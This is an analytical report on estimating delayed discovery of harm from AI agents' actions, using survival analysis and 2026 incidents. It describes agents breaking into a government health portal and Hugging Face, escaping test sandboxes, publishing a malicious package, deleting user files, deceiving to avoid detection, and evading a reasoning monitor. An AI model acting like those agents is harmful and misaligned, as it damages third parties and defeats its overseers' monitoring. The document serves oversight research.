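# Late-discovered harm from AI agent actions: how discovery delay hides it and how it can be estimated

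## The dates between an agent's action and the discovery of its harm

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Companies that run agents use checks, from permission rules to human approval, which stop some harmful actions. Others go through, and sometimes nobody notices the harm for weeks or months. Anyone who counts harmful actions before then gets a number that is too low, and the shortfall is usually worst for the most recent actions. Medical statisticians, insurers, ecologists and software engineers have methods for estimating what remains undiscovered in similar problems. No published study seems to have fitted those methods to harm from agents' actions. For now, their use on agents can be illustrated only with invented numbers and a few real incidents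 whose dates are public.

### The Medicare portal

One such incident began in June 2026, when OpenAI was running an experimental model internally without the full set of safeguards it applies to its public products. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. After having trouble getting the figure, the model found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

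Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, gives them in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The agent got in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had an internal record of the incident from a retrospective review, which is a search of old agent records for harm that people missed when it happened. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told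 the public on 24 September while in New York, where it was still Wednesday the 23rd, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) shows.

Press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), put the delay between the breach and the email at 84 days. This count mixes time zones because it runs from 18 June, the American date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Albanese gave the same two dates in the official transcript, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The delay is 83 days if both dates are Australian or both are American, since it was still 9 September in the United States when the email went out. Mixing time zones may also explain why TechRadar says OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August.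 A one-day error hardly matters in a delay this long, but it would for harms discovered within hours. Keeping every timestamp in a single time zone avoids the problem.

### Seven dates

The Medicare case separates into seven dates, and most incidents should have the same ones, though some may coincide and others may never arrive.

| Date | What happens | Medicare portal (Australian dates) | Days since the action |
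|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent acts | 19 June | 0 |
| Onset of harm | The damage or violation begins | 19 June | 0 |
| Detection | Someone recognises the harm | by 12 August | at most 54 |
| Attribution | Someone establishes that an agent caused it, and whose | by 12 August | at most 54 |
| Confirmation | Someone checks the finding and it holds up | 15 September, by the agency | 88 |
| Notification | The finder tells the affected party | 10 September | 83 |
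| Publication | The public learns of it | 24 September | 97 |

Action and onset share a date here because the break-in was itself the harm, but harm can also begin long after the action. If an agent switches off a backup job in March and the disk fails in October, the damage comes seven months after the action. Detection and attribution also share a date here, because OpenAI found the incident in the records of its own agents. If Services Australia had first found a strange file on its server, it would have detected the incident without knowing who was responsible, and finding out could have taken a long time.

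Confirmation is the least clear of the seven dates. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", as reported in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, so the company presumably confirmed the facts at some point before 10 September. The agency did its own checks after the email, which is why the table runs out of order. People can also discover how bad a harm was after they discover the harm itself. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials. OpenAI's public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), includes credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to the text that IT-Online carries.

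Discovery took OpenAI at most 54 days. It took Services Australia 84 days if discovery means staff seeing the email, or 88 if it means staff confirming the vulnerability. The press figure happens to be right for the first of these intervals. The Prime Minister's office heard on day 92, nine days after the email, and the public on day 97. Much of the criticism of OpenAI concerned the 29 days or more between its own record and its email. That interval measures how fast the company passed on what it knew, not how hard the harm was to find.

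Different remedies also shorten different intervals. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved Services Australia most of the day and a half that the email sat unread, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the email arrived. The publication date depends partly on policy. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six incident reports, but the Medicare case was not among them. Tom's Hardware attributes its absence to the framework's "Slow Track" for cases affecting third parties. Delays measured from published reports will therefore partly reflect disclosure policy as well as the time taken to discover the harm.

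From here on, "discovery delay" means the time from an agent's action to when anyone first recognises its harm. For the Medicare portal, that is at most 54 days. Measuring from the action is practical because the agent's operator normally has a log entry for it but often doesn't know when the harm began. However, this measure doesn't separate the time the harm took to develop from the time people took to notice it.

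### What counts as harm, and as an action

Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" and the access unauthorised, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A company that counts only leaked personal records would record no harm from this incident, while one that counts every unauthorised access would record one. Either rule is defensible if the company chooses it before seeing the cases. Otherwise, the harm rate can change even when the agents' behaviour doesn't.

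Harm here means a loss, or a breach of someone's rights or permissions, that an action caused and that a reviewer with all the facts would record under a rule fixed beforehand. Because the definition assumes a reviewer with all the facts, whether an action was harmful does not depend on whether anyone investigates it. Some cases are still borderline. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of the Victorian health department, and the company says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. The answer depends on the data owner's access policy.

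A safeguard is any check that can stop or hold an agent's action before it takes effect. An executed action is one that the safeguards let through and the agent carried out. This includes actions where the agent found a way around a check, as it did with the portal's refusals. The Medicare run included many commands and file requests, so an analyst could count it as one action or as dozens. This choice changes both the numerator and the denominator of any harm rate, so it has to stay the same throughout a comparison.

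### An invented company

Some of the arithmetic is easier to follow when the truth is known, so this example is invented. A company's agent executes 100,000 consequential actions a month, meaning actions that change or reach something outside the agent's own workspace. Of these, 100 are harmful. People will eventually discover 80 of the harmful actions, after delays that average 3 months and follow an exponential distribution (many short delays, a few very long ones), and will never discover the other 20. None of these numbers is an estimate, and a single delay of 54 days in Australia is not evidence for them. To keep the sums simple, the example treats all of a month's actions as happening on one day.

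Three different harm rates describe this company:

- The residual harm rate is the share of executed actions that are harmful, whether or not anyone ever finds out. It is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.
- The eventually discovered rate is the share of executed actions whose harm someone will discover at some time, given unlimited waiting. It is 80 in 100,000, or 0.08%.
- The discovered-to-date rate is the share of executed actions whose harm someone has discovered by the day of counting. It starts at zero and climbs towards 0.08%.

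The company can read only the discovered-to-date rate from its own records. To judge whether its safeguards are good enough, it needs the residual harm rate, and the discovered-to-date rate will not become that rate however long the company waits.

### Age, censoring and the discovery curve

How far the discovered-to-date rate has risen depends on the age of the actions, which is the time from each action to the day of counting. Statisticians also call this the follow-up time. On 1 August, the Medicare break-in was 43 days old and nobody had recognised any harm. An analyst counting that day could record only that discovery, if it ever came, would take more than 43 days. This is called right censoring, which means knowing only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. By 1 September, the harm had been discovered, and the analyst could record a delay of 54 days or a little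 less.

A censored action, one with no known harm so far, still provides information, and an older one provides more. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Provided somebody was looking, there have been far more opportunities to discover any harm from a run that month than from a run last week.

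The survival function, S(t), puts this into numbers. Take the harms that people will discover at some time, and ask what share of them is still undiscovered at age t. That share is S(t). It begins at 1 and falls towards 0. The discovery curve is its complement, the share already discovered by age t:

F(t) = 1 − S(t)

In the invented company, with t in months, S(t) = e^(−t/3). At three months S is about 0.37 and F about 0.63, so people have found 51 of the 80 discoverable harms and the discovered-to-date rate stands at 0.051%. In general, as long as every action in the group has the same age,

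discovered-to-date rate = eventually discovered rate × F(age).

A real company does not know either quantity on the right, and F must refer only to the discoverable harms. A curve drawn for all 100 harmful actions would level off at 80%.

The hazard of discovery, f(t)/S(t), is the chance per unit of time that a harm still hidden at age t is discovered then, where f(t) is the rate at which F is rising. For the 80 discoverable harms, the hazard is constant at one third per month. Any of them that is still hidden has a 28% chance of being discovered in the next month, whether it has been hidden for a day or a year. This is slightly less than a third because the hazard applies only while the harm stays hidden. For all 100 harmful actions together, the hazard falls from about 0.27 per month at the start to about 0.02 after a year, because by then most of the remaining harms are the 20 that nobody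 will find. A decline in discoveries can therefore mean either that little harm is left or that the remaining harm is hard to discover.

Real hazards are unlikely to be this smooth. OpenAI began its review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and it found the Medicare break-in within weeks. The hazard for this harm was presumably close to zero before the review. It rose mainly because people started searching, not because of the action's age.

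### No known harm

After three months, the invented company has discovered harm from 51 actions and none from the other 99,949. Of those others, 99,900 are harmless, 29 caused harm that will be discovered later, and 20 caused harm that will never be discovered. The company's records don't distinguish between these three groups. A medical trial that follows patients until death is easier to analyze, because every patient still alive at the end will eventually die and only the date is missing. Almost all agent actions, however, will never have a discovery date, mostly because they caused no harm.

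The Medicare break-in could easily have stayed in the last group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" if his company had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese wants the official investigation to establish why the government's own systems missed it, Cyprus Mail reports. At the same hearing, Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, and Anthropic, a competitor, said it was not aware of any involving Australian government sites. Both statements cover only incidents discovered to date. How reassuring they are depends on how old the actions are and how hard each company has searched, which a count of discovered incidents doesn't show.

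Two variations on the invented company show that a count of discovered harms does not determine the total. At age one month, the company knows of about 23 harms. A company with 160 discoverable harms and an average delay of six and a half months would also know of about 23, but would eventually discover twice as many. Waiting longer would distinguish these two companies because their discovery curves separate. A second variation has the same 80 discoverable harms and the same delays as the original company, but not its 20 hidden harms. Its discoveries follow the same pattern as the original's at every age, though its residual harm rate is a fifth lower. No amount of waiting or analysis of discovery dates alone can distinguish this company from the original. That requires other evidence, such as a fresh search through a sample of the actions nobody has complained about, using a method that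 can find what the usual routes miss.

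## Who discovers the harm: evidence from agent incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old test records for anything similar. Its findings, and what it missed at first, are the best-documented example so far of late-discovered harm from AI agents.

### Retrospective review

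Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the first account of the search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. These evaluations ask a model to break into simulated computers, usually with no internet connection. In six of the runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest happened in April.

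Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search. By the next day, 24 July, it had identified all three incidents, uncovering harm that had gone undetected since April. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Until then, Anthropic and Irregular had little reason to look for a break-in at a real company. Neither knew that the test machines had a live internet connection, so such a break-in presumably seemed impossible. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

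The July search was also incomplete. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI-driven search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident. It dated from January, three months before the earliest case known until then. The known total rose to seven runs in four incidents.

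Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones. Because a Claude model was the main judge of whether Claude models had done harm, any weakness it shared with them could leave harm hidden.

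The severity of the incidents was still unclear after they were discovered. In July Anthropic wrote that in the most serious one Claude had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

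METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees in mid-October. As of late October, METR does not seem to have published its findings on the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, is based only on that risk report and does not include an investigation of the incidents.

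A retrospective review can find harm that nobody has complained about, as far back as the records go, but only if the reviewers know what to search for. Signs of internet access are a good clue to a break-in, but they wouldn't help find a customer whom an agent had wrongly refused a refund. Reviews also tend to start because of bad news from elsewhere, as Anthropic's did after OpenAI's disclosure and OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack.

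### Live monitoring

Software that monitors an agent while it works can find harm much sooner. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run, and it has since revised its procedures for stopping runs.

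OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. The monitoring system had flagged some of them less severely than the company expected. Sometimes an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was mistaken for evidence that it had never got out. An alert therefore leads to a discovery only when someone reads it correctly. Similarly, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms.

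Anthropic has also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that can block an action before it takes effect reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which checks a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident involving the model Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Each of the seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a correct live alert would have left time to limit the damage.

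This kind of monitoring catches harm only if someone has switched it on for that activity and the harm is visible when the agent acts. A live monitor would record an agent switching off a backup job, but not the disk failure months later.

### Affected parties and their automated defences

Hugging Face itself brought the attack on its systems to light. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI, notes that Hugging Face had by then also reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face could see the effects on its own systems, but much of the evidence about the cause was in OpenAI's records.

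Those records contained warnings well before July. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since 12 May. One OpenAI team saw this in late May but let them continue and did not alert senior staff.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator access on 26 June to an internal system that OpenAI uses to store software. On 4 July the agents overloaded the system and it stopped working. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI was the affected party, and the outage seems to have alerted it to the problem more than a week after the agents gained access.

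The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so the discovery delay for that harm is at most five days. More than two months passed between the first messages in May and the discovery. That interval is useful for judging how many chances OpenAI had to prevent the attack, but it is not a discovery delay because it starts before Hugging Face was harmed.

Other victims, including Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached, noticed nothing. Victims are more likely to notice when something breaks or disappears. If an agent only copies data, everything is still where it was, so the owner has little reason to investigate. A victim who does notice may be unable to tell that an agent was involved, or whose it was.

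Automated defences can react faster than people. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a malware scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from that company to get further into its infrastructure. Defences like PyPI's respond to signs of malicious software in the places they scan, and they can limit the damage without revealing who caused it. Anthropic learned about the package through its own search in July.

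Discovery here means that someone has recognised the harm, so the date is 24 July unless a person at PyPI or one of the affected companies understood earlier what had happened. If PyPI's automated removal of the package also counted as discovery, the delay would be about an hour.

### Outsiders, users and auditors

Companies often pay or invite other organisations to test their models, and these testers can also find harm. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident in which a misconfigured test had again given OpenAI's models access to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. Testers usually have detailed records of what an agent did in their environments, but they cannot see what it does elsewhere.

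People without access to private records can still find what agents leave in public. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents began posting there. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. They counted roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

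The moderators had noticed something was wrong at least 66 days before the researchers' report, though they may have taken the posts for ordinary spam. Someone at OpenAI had probably noticed too, because the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers added a public explanation of what had happened. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which must have made this easier. An agent that left anonymous edits on a busier site would be much harder to trace.

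Publicity also gives other people a reason to search. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Independent researchers found that agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Journalists can also force a disclosure. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki episode until Reuters made it public. Neither researchers nor journalists would have had much chance of finding the Medicare break-in, because its traces were on a government server and in OpenAI's logs.

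Users notice harm to their own work. In July, users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and entire databases without permission, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). A business that loses its main database will usually know within hours. If an agent deletes an archive that the business opens once a year, or changes a few numbers in a spreadsheet, the user may take months to notice. Users complain when they need something and find it missing, so complaints overrepresent sudden and obvious losses.

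Some agents also make harm harder to discover. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted scope and practised deception, a category that includes steps to avoid detection. The list can contain only cases in which the deception was eventually discovered, so it can't show how often deception succeeds.

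None of the incidents described here came to light through a routine financial or security audit. Auditors work to a schedule and don't need a complaint or scandal to start looking, so they might find an agent's duplicate payment or an access permission that nobody approved. But they often examine only a sample of records, and they would probably miss harm that leaves the accounts balanced and the permissions in order. That audits found none of these incidents is weak evidence about how useful audits are, because companies have little reason to publicise routine findings and most of the incidents occurred in research and testing.

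### How OpenAI's counts grew

OpenAI's review has kept finding more activity. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said in late July that its agent had accessed four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had found nothing else of comparable severity. On 16 September it published the six incident reports that left out the Medicare case. Later that month it said it had notified dozens of outside organisations. By 26 September the number had passed 100, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reported that four of them were Australian government bodies. No higher total seems to have appeared by late October.

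These numbers can't be read as a trend because they count different things. Some count accounts, others incident reports or organisations, and one organisation can have several accounts or appear in several incidents. The threshold for inclusion also changed. The four accounts were part of a serious attack, while the later notifications also covered agents that had bypassed paywalls. Notifications also lag behind discoveries, as in the Medicare case.

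Most of the growth probably came from searching, not from agents becoming more harmful over those two months. OpenAI is analysing about 50 petabytes of data and expects the work to take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It ranks cases by the type and severity of their effect on others, a spokesperson told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*), but it is also examining milder abuse such as spam. If the ranking works, reviewers should find the worst cases first, and the count should keep rising as they reach milder ones. Later discoveries will then look less serious on average, even if agents behave as before.

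*Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September (Mills, 2026), gives a much larger figure. According to its unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These include failed attempts to get past a safeguard, and some come from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. The sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the incidents. The figure can't serve as a count of harmful executed actions, and it doesn't show that the other incidents were harmless, since the investigations were still under way.

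### The delays so far

The table gives the discovery delay for each incident with usable dates and lists three others whose delay is unknown. Where only the month is public, the table gives a range from the shortest possible delay to the longest.

| Incident | Action | First known discovery | Channel | Discovery delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | Live monitoring | about 15 minutes |
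| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by 16 July | Affected party | at most 5 days |
| Agents gain control of OpenAI's software store | 26 June | by 8 July | Affected party, after an outage | at most 12 days |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates; a day earlier in the US) | 19 June | by 12 August | Retrospective review | at most 54 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents from the July search | April to July | 24 July | Retrospective review | 85–114 days for the earliest |
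| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Retrospective review | 182–242 days |
| Agents post on the German wiki | by June | June | Affected party | unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' files | by 12 July | by 12 July | Users | unknown |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | unknown | by 29 July | Outside tester | unknown |

The delays range from minutes to more than six months, and the longest are for harms found by retrospective reviews. Those delays are long because nobody started looking until late July, when some of the harms were already months old. Once it began, Anthropic's review took a day to find its first three incidents.

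One disclosure explains much of the table. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, probably as a result, Irregular told OpenAI about the incident with OpenAI's models. Anthropic also urged other companies to search their records. METR (2026) reported that by the end of August it had made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. These searches were not independent, and the discoveries cluster in July and August even though the actions go back to January.

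If OpenAI's disclosure had come three months later, the delays from the retrospective reviews would probably have been about three months longer, even if the agents and the harm they did were the same. An average of the delays in the table would therefore mostly reflect when the Hugging Face attack happened, and would be a poor guide to how long the next harm will stay hidden, especially now that both companies monitor more of their agents' activity.

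The data are right-truncated, meaning they include only harms that have already been discovered, so long delays are missing. An action in September can appear in a table drawn up in October only if its harm was discovered within weeks. The one September action here has a delay of 15 minutes. Harms from other September actions may be discovered next year, and until then recent delays will look shorter than they are.

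The incidents also come mostly from two companies that searched their records and published what they found. A company that has never searched may have just as much unreported harm in its logs. Most of the cases involve agents in research or testing, often without the safeguards used in the companies' public products, so they are weak evidence about agents doing ordinary office work. The table also doesn't show what share of all harm each channel finds. Retrospective reviews appear often because two large companies carried them out in the same summer, and audits may be missing only because nobody has published the results of one.

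## How long discovery takes for data breaches, software defects and fraud

The agent incidents with public dates are too few, and too closely tied to one summer's searches, to show how long harm usually stays hidden. Investigators of data breaches, fraud and software flaws have dated thousands of cases. Typical delays in those cases range from days to years, partly because the harms differ and partly because each field measures delay from a different starting point.

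The main source on breaches is the *M-Trends 2026 Report*, based on attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The main source on fraud is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of people who investigate frauds by employees against their own employers. Three studies cover software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit: *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, 2017) and *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022).

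| Source | Cases | Start and end of the clock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Targeted attacks investigated in 2025 | Attacker's entry to detection | Median 14 days |
| ACFE | 2,402 completed investigations, each the examiner's largest | Start of the fraud to detection | Median 12 months, plus the distribution in bands |
| Ozment and Schechter | Vulnerabilities already in the first version of OpenBSD they studied | Release of that version to report | Median at least 2.6 years |
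| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 vulnerabilities known to a private group | The group's discovery to public knowledge | Mean 6.9 years, plus quartiles |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Fixed vulnerabilities in large open-source projects | Introduction of the flaw to its fix | Mean about 4 years, plus the shape of the distribution |

All five datasets contain only cases that somebody has found, so the slowest discoveries are missing.

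### Data breaches

Security companies measure discovery delay as dwell time, which SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines as the number of days an attacker is in the victim's systems before detection. Mandiant's median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 16 by 2022 and 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. According to Mandiant (2025), the 2024 rise was the first since its reports began in 2010. The company attributes the 2025 rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of intrusion had a median dwell time of 122 days.

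In 2025, organisations found 52% of the breaches themselves, after a median of about nine days. Outsiders told them about another 34%, after a median of 25 days (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). Attackers announced the remaining 14%. For 2024, *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives medians of 10 days for internal discovery, 26 for notification by outsiders and 5 for notification by attackers. Help Net Security gives 11 days for outsiders in 2024, but this is probably a mistake, because 11 days was the median for all breaches that year.

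In Mandiant's figures for 2025, the median delay fell by about a day for both internal and outside discovery, and organisations found a larger share of breaches themselves. The overall median still rose by three days, which is possible because it depends on how delays are spread within each group as well as on each group's median. Slightly fewer breaches were discovered within a week, and more took between a week and six months. Attackers may also have waited longer before announcing themselves.

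The median also depends on which customers are counted. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) gives figures from Sophos, another security company. The median was seven days among organisations that called Sophos in to respond to an incident, but two days once customers whose systems Sophos monitors continuously were included. A security company can therefore report a shorter median because it has signed up more monitored customers, even if nothing has changed for anyone else.

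### Attackers who announce themselves

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, so they eventually have to tell the victim. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the breach from the attacker. This shortens the delay before discovery. In Sophos's incident-response cases, the median delay was 4 days for ransomware and 11.5 days for everything else.

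Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations, so ransomware attackers announced themselves in roughly 6% of all cases. More than half of the attackers' announcements must have come from other attacks, presumably thefts of data followed by extortion. In September 2025, for example, a group claiming to belong to the CL0P gang emailed users of an Oracle business system, saying it had stolen their documents. Mandiant found evidence that the break-ins had begun by August.

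In these cases, the dwell time mostly measures how long the attacker wanted to stay hidden. If extortion became less profitable and the gangs gave it up, the median dwell time would probably rise even if defences had not worsened. A falling median can likewise mean that more attackers are announcing themselves.

### Why a median of days can hide a tail of years

Breaches involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers lasting secret access, had an average dwell time of 393 days. If every breach had the same chance of being discovered each day, a median dwell time of 14 days would mean that only about one breach in 400 lasted 122 days and practically none lasted a year. The long cases must therefore belong to a group that is much harder to find.

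A small group of hard-to-find breaches can have little effect on the median discovery delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of breaches are easy to find, with a median delay of 10 days, and 20% are hard to find, with a median of 122 days. Suppose also that the hazard of discovery is constant within each group. The median for all breaches is then between 13 and 14 days, but the mean is about 47 days and one breach in 40 is still undiscovered after a year.

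Suppose the hard cases take twice as long to discover, so their median is 244 days. The overall median rises by less than half a day, but the mean rises to about 82 days, and the share still hidden after a year nearly triples, to 7%. An analyst needs the tail of the distribution to judge how much harm from old actions is still hidden, and Mandiant's headline median doesn't provide it.

### Fraud by employees

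ACFE publishes the distribution of fraud durations in bands. Victims detected 33% of the frauds within six months, 56% within a year and 78% within two years, while 5% lasted more than five years. If the chance of detecting an ongoing fraud were constant from month to month and the median were still 12 months, these figures would be 29%, 50%, 75% and 3%. The actual distribution is a little more spread out, but an exponential curve fits it fairly well. The mean duration is probably at least 17 months.

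More frauds fall between 19 and 24 months (13%) than between 13 and 18 (9%), probably because examiners round to two years. They may also round to one year, which would make the median of exactly 12 months less precise than it looks. The median has been 12 months in the last three editions, down from 18 in 2016.

ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, which probably overstates how long the typical fraud lasts, because larger frauds tend to last longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years. Examiners could submit only completed investigations in which they were reasonably sure who was responsible, so the data leave out unsolved frauds.

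A fraud's duration is also measured from the first theft. If an employee steals once a month for a year and is then caught, the fraud lasted about 12 months, but the average theft stayed hidden for only about six. An agent's action is a single event, so its discovery delay corresponds to the delay for one theft, not to the duration of the whole fraud.

Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common route. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers, suppliers and anonymous callers. Frauds discovered through tips had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those found by automated transaction monitoring and 6 for those found by surveillance. Those two methods together found only about 5% of the cases.

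More monitoring might not have halved the other delays, because automated checks find frauds that leave the patterns they look for, and those frauds may be easier to find by any method. ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one. Hotlines may not account for the whole difference, because organisations that have them probably have other controls too.

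Fraud seems to take longer to discover when the perpetrator has more authority. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 and those by owners or executives 23. Senior people can approve their own transactions or override checks, and colleagues may be slower to question them.

### Vulnerabilities in software

A vulnerability can go unnoticed in a program for years, and usually nobody recorded when it was introduced. Researchers have to infer the date from the project's version history, which shows when each line was last changed. They find the lines that the fix replaced and look up the earlier edits that last changed them. One of those edits is the suspected source.

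Often, any of several earlier edits could have introduced the vulnerability. In an invented case, a fix made in 2024 replaces three lines that programmers last edited in 2016, 2020 and 2023, and the 2023 edit only changed some spacing. If a researcher picks the latest edit, the estimate is that the vulnerability existed for one year. Picking the earliest gives eight years, and averaging the three gives a little over four. If the 2016 edit caused the problem, the one-year estimate is seven years too short.

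Other errors are harder to spot. A fix that adds a missing check may not replace any lines, so the researcher has to guess the defect's age from the lines around the new check. If programmers copied the code from another project, the history may begin on the day they copied it, which makes the estimated lifetime too short. The estimate is too long if an old line was harmless until somebody changed a different part of the program.

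Alexopoulos and colleagues could not date each vulnerability reliably, so they estimated average lifetimes over large samples. Individual errors partly cancel in such averages, as long as they aren't all in the same direction. The average lifetime was about four years, but it varied from about two years in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The distribution was roughly exponential. In an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, the median is 2.8 years and 8% of vulnerabilities survive for more than ten years. These lifetimes end with the fix, so they include the time programmers took to repair the flaw after someone found it.

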